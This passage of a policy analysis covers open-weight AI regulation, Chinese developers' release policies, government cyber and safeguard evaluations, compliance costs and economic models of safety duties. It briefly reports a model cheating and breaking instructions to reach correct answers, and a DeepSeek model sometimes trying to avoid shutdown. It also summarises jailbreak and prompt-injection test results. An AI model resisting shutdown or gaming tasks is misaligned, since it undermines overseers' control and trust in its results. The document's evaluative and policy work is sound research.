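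The October draft is much more lenient towards open models than either idea, but China may still change its position. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might eventually consider some models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". A developer that moved to China to avoid American safety duties could therefore face stricter ones a few years later.

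### What Chinese developers do before release

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that covered testing their models for risks. The following month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that concern in China about AI risk was growing as models became more capable. But outsiders could see little of what the companies did, so they couldn't judge it. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a report, with no details of when or how, that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for the gravest risks. Experts blamed the secrecy on the authorities' sensitivity about AI's dangers, which made companies reluctant to alarm the market. Chinese developers may therefore have tested more than they published.

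Developers became more open about their precautions in 2026. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but delayed publishing its weights, and it restricted the most sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects. Z.ai has since published the weights. A delay gives defenders time to fix their software, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous once people can download it.

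Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data while keeping the model's general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This suits an open model better than teaching it to refuse, because an attacker who wants the missing skill has to find suitable data and retrain the model. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Since the most capable models at hacking are closed, Moonshot could publish the best open hacking model and still meet that aim.

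DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, has gone furthest in its written policy. On December 3, 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest English account. The policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights, so a model that is safe enough for DeepSeek's own website may still be too dangerous to publish.

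The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, then places it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety evaluation |
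| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against risk limits, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient margin below the risk limits, and approval by the committee |

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model without the safeguards added to its hosted version. In a Beijing News report, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, 赵 (2026) lists three questions that evaluators must answer in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The second question is less useful for an open model, because a user can retrain it to increase that tendency.

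The tiers make sense because a model weaker than one already online adds little risk. But they also depend on what competitors release. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 may become L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. One careless developer anywhere could weaken DeepSeek's precautions, even if DeepSeek's policy stayed the same.

Nobody outside DeepSeek enforces its policy. The company describes the policy as an internal framework and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the most capable models (钛媒体, *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策*, 2026). The company's committee has at least seven members from departments such as safety, law, product and management, and invites outside experts when necessary, 刘 reports for the business news outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). 刘 doubts that such commitments will always survive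 a conflict with commercial interests, a doubt that also applies to American companies.

If DeepSeek follows its new policy, it will be more careful than Meta was with Llama 4, which Meta released without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

### How Chinese models perform in outside tests

The most detailed public tests of Chinese open models come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It gave the model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far the model got towards a working attack. It also set the model hacking puzzles from a university training platform. American companies switched off the safeguards around their hosted models for these tests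 so that the scores would reflect ability.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning browser flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Solving hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten attack-building tasks that testers gave it without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

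CAISI also tested whether an outsider could hijack the model while it worked for someone else, for example by hiding instructions in an email. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 withstood attacks tailored to it for longer than other open models did, but not for as long as the closed American models did.

These results are better than those from CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for the American models. The two evaluations used different methods and models from different companies, so they don't show how much Chinese safeguards as a whole have improved.

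These comparisons do not directly measure relative hazard. In the safeguard tests, the American models were closed and had their hosted filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards its developer had trained into the weights. Part of the difference therefore reflects whether the models were closed or open, rather than whether they were American or Chinese. Because users can remove an open model's refusals, CAISI treats its prompt-based results as only a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

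An open model's abilities therefore matter more than its refusals. Whether a Chinese replacement is more dangerous than the American open model it replaces depends mainly on which is more capable. If the American model would have been no better than Amazon's Ergo and the replacement was as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the replacement could be more dangerous even if Moonshot had tested it just as carefully. If the American model would have been close to the best closed models, a weaker Chinese replacement would probably be less dangerous.

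CAISI has an interest in these results. Its parent department promotes American industry and administers the controls on chip exports to China. When CAISI announced its 2025 findings, it warned that DeepSeek's security shortcomings and censorship might threaten national security. Its methods provide some protection against bias. In its spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI chose the tests before seeing any results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It has also published findings that favour Chinese companies, including that V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

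DeepSeek also has an interest in the result. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose, but only matched one about eight months old on CAISI's. CAISI's estimate is more credible because some of its tests used questions DeepSeek could not have seen, although outsiders cannot rerun those tests.

The next major evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), used the same browser flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the best American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

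On October 30 Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation in which GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). Irregular, a private company that tests AI security, found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks. In separate tests, the model broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). CAISI's July scores for GLM-5.2 are therefore an outdated measure of what Chinese open models can do.

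In November 2026 Concordia AI published an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model sometimes tried to avoid being shut down, and did so more often when it ran without the provider's safeguards.

The evidence supports part of the fourth premise. Chinese law largely lets developers decide how to handle the dangerous abilities of their open models, and outside tests have found weaknesses in these models' safeguards. But some Chinese developers now take precautions that American developers of open models have not always taken, and most of the measured gap in safeguards is between open and closed models.

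### Where a developer would go

An American developer that wanted to escape a safety duty would probably not choose China. It would lose easy access to American chips and have to satisfy Chinese regulators before offering a public chatbot there. The United States, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are more realistic destinations.

The United States is the obvious destination for a European developer, and its laws are lighter for some models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, would face the EU's evaluation duty but fall below the thresholds in California and New York. But to benefit from the lighter laws, the developer would also have to give up its European users.

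The American government can also be stricter than its statutes suggest. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, according to AsiaOne. The government could not have withdrawn an open model this way, so officials might be more cautious about letting a company publish one.

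Singapore relies mainly on voluntary guidance, including a 2024 framework for generative AI and free software that companies can use to test their systems. At the start of 2026, neither Singapore nor the United Arab Emirates had a general law requiring developers to test their most advanced models. Both are less careful than the EU or California by the standard of binding law.

Developer practice in the Emirates is harder to judge. The government of Abu Dhabi funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which publishes the Falcon open models, so the government could influence a release even without a law. The institute and the Abu Dhabi company G42 signed the safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as did Z.ai (then called Zhipu), Meta and Mistral. Critics later found Meta's and Mistral's testing inadequate, so a signature is only weak evidence that a developer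 is careful.

### Chinese companies in Singapore

Several AI companies have moved from China to Singapore. The best known is Manus, which makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or booking travel. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters to Singapore, reportedly taking about 40 key technical staff and dismissing most of its other employees in China. An American venture capital firm had recently invested in Manus, while the US government was restricting American investment in Chinese AI. Manus also relied on Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Access to capital and technology explains the move better than safety rules do.

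Meta later agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion, but in April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. AsiaOne reports that China has also investigated Manus and other AI start-ups that moved abroad to see whether they broke export control laws. These investigations may make other Chinese founders more reluctant to leave.

Regulation unrelated to safety could also have influenced such moves. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that lighter rules and easier funding had attracted some Chinese AI founders to Singapore. China's requirements for chatbots are mostly about content, so a company that moves to avoid them escapes censorship more than safety testing, and its move could have almost no effect on safety.

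Manus builds products on other companies' models, so its move is poor evidence about developers of open models. The leading ones have stayed in China, where they can now raise large sums. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by July. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from the Chinese companies Tencent and CATL. Developers that can raise this much at home have less reason to leave than Manus had.

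### Users who switch to Chinese models

Users have moved far more than developers have. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than the American share of 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones. That month, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models.

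More recent figures point the same way. On November 30, 2026, Yicai reported that Chinese models were handling nine times as many requests a week as foreign ones. The figure may cover only one group of services. It counts requests rather than people, so a few automated programs could have a large effect, and it would exclude anyone running an open model privately. Download counts are also an unreliable measure of use, since one person can download a model many times and never use it.

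Safety duties probably didn't cause the early growth, since most of it came before the European and Californian laws applied. Price and licensing are better explanations. Chinese companies were making their licences more permissive over the same period. The licence for the largest Qwen 2.5 model restricted its use, but Qwen3's licence let people use, modify and redistribute it freely.

How switching to a Chinese open model affects safety depends on what a company used before. A company that replaces a hosted American model with a Chinese one on its own servers loses the provider's monitoring and filters. A company that was already running Llama on its own servers didn't have those protections. Its risk might even fall if the Chinese model is harder to hijack, and CAISI's tests found that GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open models.

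Adoption figures are a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one copy of a capable model. People who want an open model for hacking can already download GLM-5.3. A duty that stops an American release changes what they can do only if that release would have been more useful to them than the Chinese models already online.

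## Compliance costs, concentration and safety

Even if no developer moves abroad, safety regulation can change which ones survive at home. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, documents and testers whether it has 50 employees or 50,000. Small developers therefore pay more in proportion to their size. If some of them leave the market, a few large firms will hold more of it, as happened for a while among makers of website tools after the GDPR.

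### The same bill for a small and a large developer

Arcee AI, an American start-up that publishes its models' weights, is an example of a small developer. It trained its largest model, Trinity Large, in six months for about $20 million, according to PulseAugur's *Arcee AI goes all-in on open models built in the U.S*. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives the cluster size as 2,048 chips. Frontier developers now use clusters of about 100,000 chips, and *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of a leading 2026 training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a large developer spends $500 million.

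The lowest published estimate of compliance costs is for a reporting requirement. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations should report quarterly on their plans, security and safety tests. It expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total for the companies affected, which numbered at most 15 (Federal Register (2024)). *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart (2025)) divides the total by 15 to get 333 hours each, or about $19,000 at $56.40 an hour, the rate used in a Californian study of privacy compliance. Three industry groups objected that 5,000 hours was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each firm. The rule never took effect, because President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

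The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of the cost of an evaluation duty, based on the strictest draft of the Act. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than Trinity Large needed, the estimate comprises €362,500 for five extra staff to test the model for three months, €101,162 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documents and quality management. The total was about $900,000 at the exchange rate of the time.

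| Bill | Amount | Share of a $20 million budget | Share of a $500 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing, from the official hours | $19,000 | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| Filing, highest estimate | $815,500 | 4.1% | 0.16% |
| Evaluation and documents | $900,000 | 4.5% | 0.18% |

The small developer's burden is 25 times heavier in every row because its budget is 25 times smaller. The amounts are very uncertain. The two filing estimates differ by a factor of more than 40, and if only five companies had been affected, the official figure would have been 1,000 hours per company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the first year's work and got answers ranging from 280 to 1,140 hours. Government auditors who reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

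The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, called the compliance costs negligible, at no more than 1.34% of a developer's investment. That percentage depends on even the smallest developer in its comparison having invested €61 million, including about €41 million for staff, which it based on half of OpenAI's wage bill. Arcee invested about a third of that total, so the costs would be 4.5% of its investment.

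A compliance cost of that size would probably not stop Arcee from publishing a model, but it could stop a university group with $2 million to spend, since it would take 45% of the group's budget. These estimates also leave out delays. If Arcee had to wait three months for test results before releasing Trinity Large, a six-month project would take nine months.

### Who falls under the threshold

Legislators can avoid most of this problem by exempting models trained with little computation. The Future Society estimates that compliance costs rise 1.7-fold between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, while investment rises 33-fold. The hardest-hit developer would spend 1.34% of its investment on compliance under a threshold of 10^24 operations, 0.42% under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and 0.07% under California's threshold of 10^26. Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations by the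 standard estimate, roughly an eighth of the EU threshold and a seventy-fifth of California's. Arcee therefore doesn't owe the evaluation costs in the table today, but would have to pay them under a law with no exemption.

A fixed threshold starts to cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. In 2024 the Commerce Department believed that virtually no model in use exceeded 10^26 operations. By October 2025 outside analysts thought a few did, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York can update its threshold more easily than California because its regulators can write rules themselves, while California's law relies on recommendations to the legislature (Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026)).

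California's second test, annual revenue above $500 million, protects small companies from costs they cannot afford. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, especially for open models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss important companies, and cites DeepSeek as a small organisation with an influential model. It also advises against relying on training computation alone.

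Any threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. In the EU, they must estimate a large training run's computation in advance and may have to notify the Commission before training ends, though they can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk (Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*). Officials would struggle to catch a developer that failed to notify them, and the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses the difficulty of verifying undeclared training runs.

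### People who modify open models

Fixed costs would be heaviest for people who adapt someone else's open model. A start-up might spend $100,000 retraining a model for hospital records. A $900,000 evaluation would cost nine times as much, so a law that treated such start-ups as full developers would end most work of this kind.

The EU's one-third threshold for modifications avoids this. Reaching it with Trinity Large would cost several million dollars. California's position is less clear because its threshold counts fine-tuning as well as the original training, and Brookings notes that a developer must publish a transparency report before modifying a frontier model. Someone who lightly retrains an open model already above 10^26 operations might therefore have to publish a report, although the revenue test would exempt a small company from the heavier duties.

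An earlier text of New York's law covered distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. It counted the new model as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). But it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, so a small company that distilled a single model would not have qualified.

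*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent audits of leading developers, counts a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends a frontier model's capabilities, for example by adding tools. This criterion is closer to what matters for safety than a count of operations, but a small company would find it harder to know in advance whether it was covered.

### How a weak duty on adapters can backfire

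A government could regulate only adapters instead of exempting them, on the theory that danger depends on how people use a model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows mathematically how this can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, a creator builds a general-purpose AI system and brings it to safety level x. An adapter then turns it into a product and raises its safety to y. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. With an equal split of revenue, and with the model's other constants set to one, the profits are:

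- creator: y/2 − x²
- adapter: y/2 − (y − x)²

Without regulation, the adapter earns most by adding 0.25 to whatever it receives. The creator, knowing this, also contributes 0.25. The product's safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the adapter, but not the creator, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The creator no longer needs to contribute anything, because the adapter must either meet the minimum alone or abandon the product. The adapter meets it and keeps a profit of only 0.005, while the creator's profit rises to 0.245. The product is slightly less safe than it would be without the law. Solving the same equations for other minimum levels shows when this problem occurs.

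| Minimum safety required of the adapter | Creator's contribution | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

A very low minimum changes nothing, because relying on it would leave the creator with a product too unsafe to sell well. A minimum above 0.5 works as intended. Minimums between 0.375 and 0.5 do harm, because they are high enough for the creator to rely on but lower than the level of safety the companies would have achieved anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful minimum exists no matter how the companies divide the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

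Regulating both companies can leave everyone better off. If the creator must reach 0.5 and the adapter 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without a law, they would not reach this outcome because neither could trust the other to invest.

The result depends on customers valuing safety enough to pay for it, and on the regulator being able to measure safety and enforce the minimum. The analysis also leaves out foreign competitors and users who deliberately remove safeguards. Most importantly for open models, it assumes that the creator receives part of the adapter's revenue. A developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from adapters has no such income to motivate investment in safety, so a duty on adapters cannot reduce that investment. The warning applies better to companies that charge adapters for access or a commercial licence.

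It still supports placing evaluation duties on original developers, as the EU and California mostly do. In an example with one creator and three adapters, regulating the creator alone raised safety slightly in all three products.

### How the definition of "open" changes releases

Three of the same researchers also co-wrote *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), which models laws that exempt open developers from some duties. It represents openness as a number from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). The law sets a threshold, θ, and a developer whose AI model is less open than this pays a penalty, p, which stands for the cost of the duties that an open developer avoids.

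Opening a model costs the developer money to document and release it, and costs it revenue from customers. In return, it gains reputation and no longer has to host the model for everyone. Holding the adapter's work and the revenue split fixed, it prefers meeting the threshold to staying closed when

p > θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁]

Here α₀ is the model's performance before adaptation, which also determines the cost of documenting and releasing it, and α₁ is its performance afterwards. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, the reputational gain from openness is ε, and the cost of hosting is c.

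Suppose both performance figures are 1, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01. The developer opens the model if the exemption is worth more than 0.67 when the law requires half openness, or more than 1.34 when it requires full openness. For a model with five times the performance, the exemption must be worth more than 3.35 even if the law requires only half openness. The same exemption can therefore be enough for a developer to open a weak model but not a strong one.

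If the definition of openness is too strict relative to the exemption it earns, developers keep their models closed and pay the penalty, so the regulation doesn't increase openness. If the definition is strict enough and the penalty high enough, the developer doesn't release the model at all. A moderate definition can benefit both developer and adapter when the model is weak, but mostly transfers income from the developer to the adapter when it is strong.

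Definitions of an open model vary widely. Qiu and colleagues point out that the EU denies its exemption to developers who charge for a model, while Singapore's framework calls for open developers to supply the code, documents and data needed to retrain the model from scratch. A developer could therefore publish the same weights in both places and count as open in only one.

The model omits safety risks and assumes that more openness is generally good, so it cannot be used to identify the safest definition. It does suggest how a safety duty could affect openness. A test that costs the same for open and closed models would not change a developer's choice between them. If open developers had to pay for extra tests, such as tests of what happens when users remove the safeguards, more of them would keep their weights private, starting with those who had only a slight preference for releasing them.

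### Companies and governments as players

In both models, the government announces a rule and companies respond, but companies also influence the rule, and governments use it to compete with each other. Lancieri and colleagues describe a trade-off. If countries tolerate differences in their rules, companies can exploit the gaps. If each country closes its own gaps by imposing its rules on everyone who enters its market, developers face incompatible requirements.

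Incompatible rules multiply developers' fixed costs. If five jurisdictions each demanded a $900,000 evaluation, the total would be 22.5% of a $20 million budget but 0.9% of a $500 million one. Small developers would benefit most if governments accepted each other's tests. Lancieri and colleagues think selective cooperation is possible where it brings clear economic gains, but warn that companies could use harmonisation to spread weak rules.

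They also see the Trump administration's January 2025 order on AI, which rescinded several earlier safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States. If a government is trying to attract companies, its forecasts that they will flee regulation elsewhere deserve some caution.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage at the public's expense (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*). Lancieri and colleagues argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so weakened enforcement of the GDPR. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* identified 249 instances that fit patterns of capture in 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three AI summits. The claim that regulation stifles innovation, which is similar to the relocation argument, was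 among the most common. The count includes instances where companies only made an argument as well as instances where they got the policy they wanted.

American state laws are a more ambiguous case. CSIS finds that the strictest proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice passed. That could be regulatory capture, or legislators may have started with duties they knew companies could perform. The effect on small developers may be similar either way. If a law copies the routines of companies with large compliance departments, it adds little work for those companies, while newcomers have to build the routines from scratch.

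### Does concentration make AI safer?

Compliance costs are probably a minor cause of concentration at the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites research finding that the cost of a final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a $500 million run would cost $1.2 billion a year later, and that $700 million increase is hundreds of times larger than any compliance cost in the table. Open developers have also pulled back for commercial reasons. VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity-Large-Thinking* reports that leading open laboratories were shifting towards proprietary products at the start of 2026, and that Meta had withdrawn from the frontier after the poor reception of Llama 4. Still, a badly designed duty could drive out some of the remaining smaller open developers.

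Having fewer firms may make supervision easier. Because the Commerce Department expected to oversee no more than 15 companies, it could plan to send each one detailed questions and require answers within 30 days. Europe's medical device assessors had thousands of applications and could not give each one this much attention. The benefit is greatest when the remaining firms keep their models closed, because officials can still order changes after release.

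Large companies can also afford better tests, but money does not guarantee them, as Meta's release of Llama 4 suggests. One financial advantage of closed models is that customers' payments can fund monitoring for as long as the model is in use.

The argument that having fewer competitors reduces racing rests mainly on theory. In a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams can sacrifice safety for speed, and adding teams can increase the danger because each has less chance of winning if it is careful. But compliance costs remove small developers whose exit would hardly slow the frontier companies. Arcee, for example, trains with a small fraction of the computation those companies use. A domestic law that drove out small American developers would also leave the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek in the race. Having fewer open developers could still reduce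 the chance that a careless one publishes a dangerous model first. That benefit is larger if the remaining firms are closed, but it also depends on what developers do in other countries.

Despite these benefits, depending on a few suppliers means that one failure can affect many users at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 was a milder example. This risk applies mainly to closed models, because people who have downloaded an open model can keep running it. But if thousands of products use modified versions of the same open model, they may all inherit the same flaw.

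Outside scrutiny also declines most when the remaining firms keep their models closed. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without its developer's help, but it needed American companies' cooperation to test their closed models fully. Arcee went further than most open developers and published a version of Trinity Large from before it was trained to follow instructions. According to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*, researchers can use it to distinguish between what a model learns from raw data and what its developer adds later. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a partial substitute for closed companies, in which independent auditors would get deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would get this access only if the companies agreed or a law required it.

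Concentration may also give the remaining companies more political influence, whether their models are open or closed. In 2023, 78% of senior European Commission officials' meetings about AI were with corporate interests, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. But the group concludes that two start-ups, Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, did most to weaken the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, because the French and German governments supported them. A small company can be influential if a government sees it as a national champion, so keeping the market open to small developers would not by itself prevent regulatory capture.

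## Do filing and evaluation duties raise or lower net safety?

Nobody has measured how a safety duty on open models changes harm worldwide, but the break-even formula can narrow down the answer for three duties. With rough values from other industries and recent model tests, filing documents makes little difference, testing a model and publishing the results probably helps somewhat, and testing with a government power to block the release could reduce harm the most or greatly increase it.

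### How each duty could reduce harm

A filing duty makes people safer only if it leads someone to act. It prompts some developers to test more thoroughly, and it gives officials advance notice. If officials learn that a model with strong hacking abilities will be released, they can warn hospitals and banks before anyone can download it. A state can also punish a developer for a false filing without having to prove that the model hurt someone.

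Publishing test results puts more pressure on developers, who may prefer to fix a weakness before their customers read about it. Businesses can use the results to pick a safer model, and security teams can learn what kinds of attacks to expect. But attackers can also use the results, for example by downloading the open model ranked highest for hacking ability. Evaluators can limit this problem by leaving out the details of successful attacks.

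A power to block matters most when a developer sees bad results and wants to publish anyway. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can, after minimal evaluation, publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Officials may also get developers to make changes without permanently blocking a model. Cody (2026) reports in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the American government lifted its June order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after nearly three weeks, once the company had agreed to additional safeguards. The developer of an open model would have to make such changes before release.

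People can support such reviews without opposing open models. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers, like developers of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

### What tests have found and changed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). In between, on July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of the model. Besides the browser flaws, the test included an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly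 protected organisations.

The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. Moonshot still published the weights on schedule, so the test does not seem to have changed the release. The test did give defenders four days' notice.

Moonshot's next model is better evidence that developers can make an open model less dangerous before release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with hacking-related material filtered out of its training, scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so it is probably the more dangerous of the two despite the filtering.

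No known evaluation duty made Moonshot filter the data. China had proposed its export controls on malware technology only a week before the announcement, and Moonshot must have done the filtering earlier, during training. The comparison shows what a willing developer can achieve, but a duty would have to get reluctant developers to make the same effort.

Changes to training data probably last longer than trained refusals, which users can remove by retraining the model. Gomes cites AISI's finding that current protections against such tampering are inadequate. Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it for ordinary purposes, and that standard tests often miss the change. An evaluation of an open model should therefore measure what the model can do with its refusals removed. A law that rewarded a high refusal rate would encourage developers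 to spend money on the protection that users can remove most easily.

### Do evaluators have the time, access and staff?

The Kimi K3 test also shows how little access evaluators can have before a release. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on one set of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as earlier open models only after Moonshot published the weights, when the results could no longer affect the decision to release them.

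American developers of closed models give evaluators more notice. According to the trade publication Forkast, CAISI gets 30 days of voluntary early access for cybersecurity tests, but only to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The arrangement doesn't cover open models, although their developers, unlike those of closed models, can't correct a mistake after release. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could also share them with foreign governments. If they can't, joint tests like the one of Kimi K3 may become impossible for American models.

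Computing costs are a secondary obstacle to evaluation. AISI estimates that one attempt by GLM-5.2 on the simulated network costs about $46, so ten cost less than $500. Skilled people cost far more, as the Future Society's estimate showed. Evaluators also have to keep building harder tests, because a test that every strong model passes no longer distinguishes between them. The best closed models already complete the simulated network in six or seven of ten attempts.

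More testing time would also make the results more reliable. AISI did not adapt its methods to get the most out of the open models it tested, and believes it slightly underestimated their capabilities as a result. An attacker can spend months on one model. If a law requires more outside tests than qualified staff can carry out, a queue can form, as it did at Europe's medical device assessors. But a duty limited to the strongest open models might cover only about a dozen releases a year.

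### Estimates for the three duties

Total harm is s(1 − e) + (1 − s)dr, where e is still the cut in harm, d the displacement rate and r the relative hazard. But s is now the share of harm, rather than of releases, that would remain if the duty made no release safer. Values marked (a) are assumptions, and the others are based on findings.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, filing | 0.97 | 0.99 (a) | 1 |
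| s, published evaluation | 0.86 | 0.95 (a) | 0.99 (a) |
| s, evaluation with power to block | 0.24 | 0.7 (a) | 0.9 (a) |
| e, filing | 0 | 0.02 (a) | 0.05 (a) |
| e, published evaluation | 0 | 0.05 (a) | 0.1 |
| e, evaluation with power to block | 0 (a) | 0.1 | 0.3 (a) |
| d, all three duties | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 (a) |
| r, all three duties | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3 (a) |

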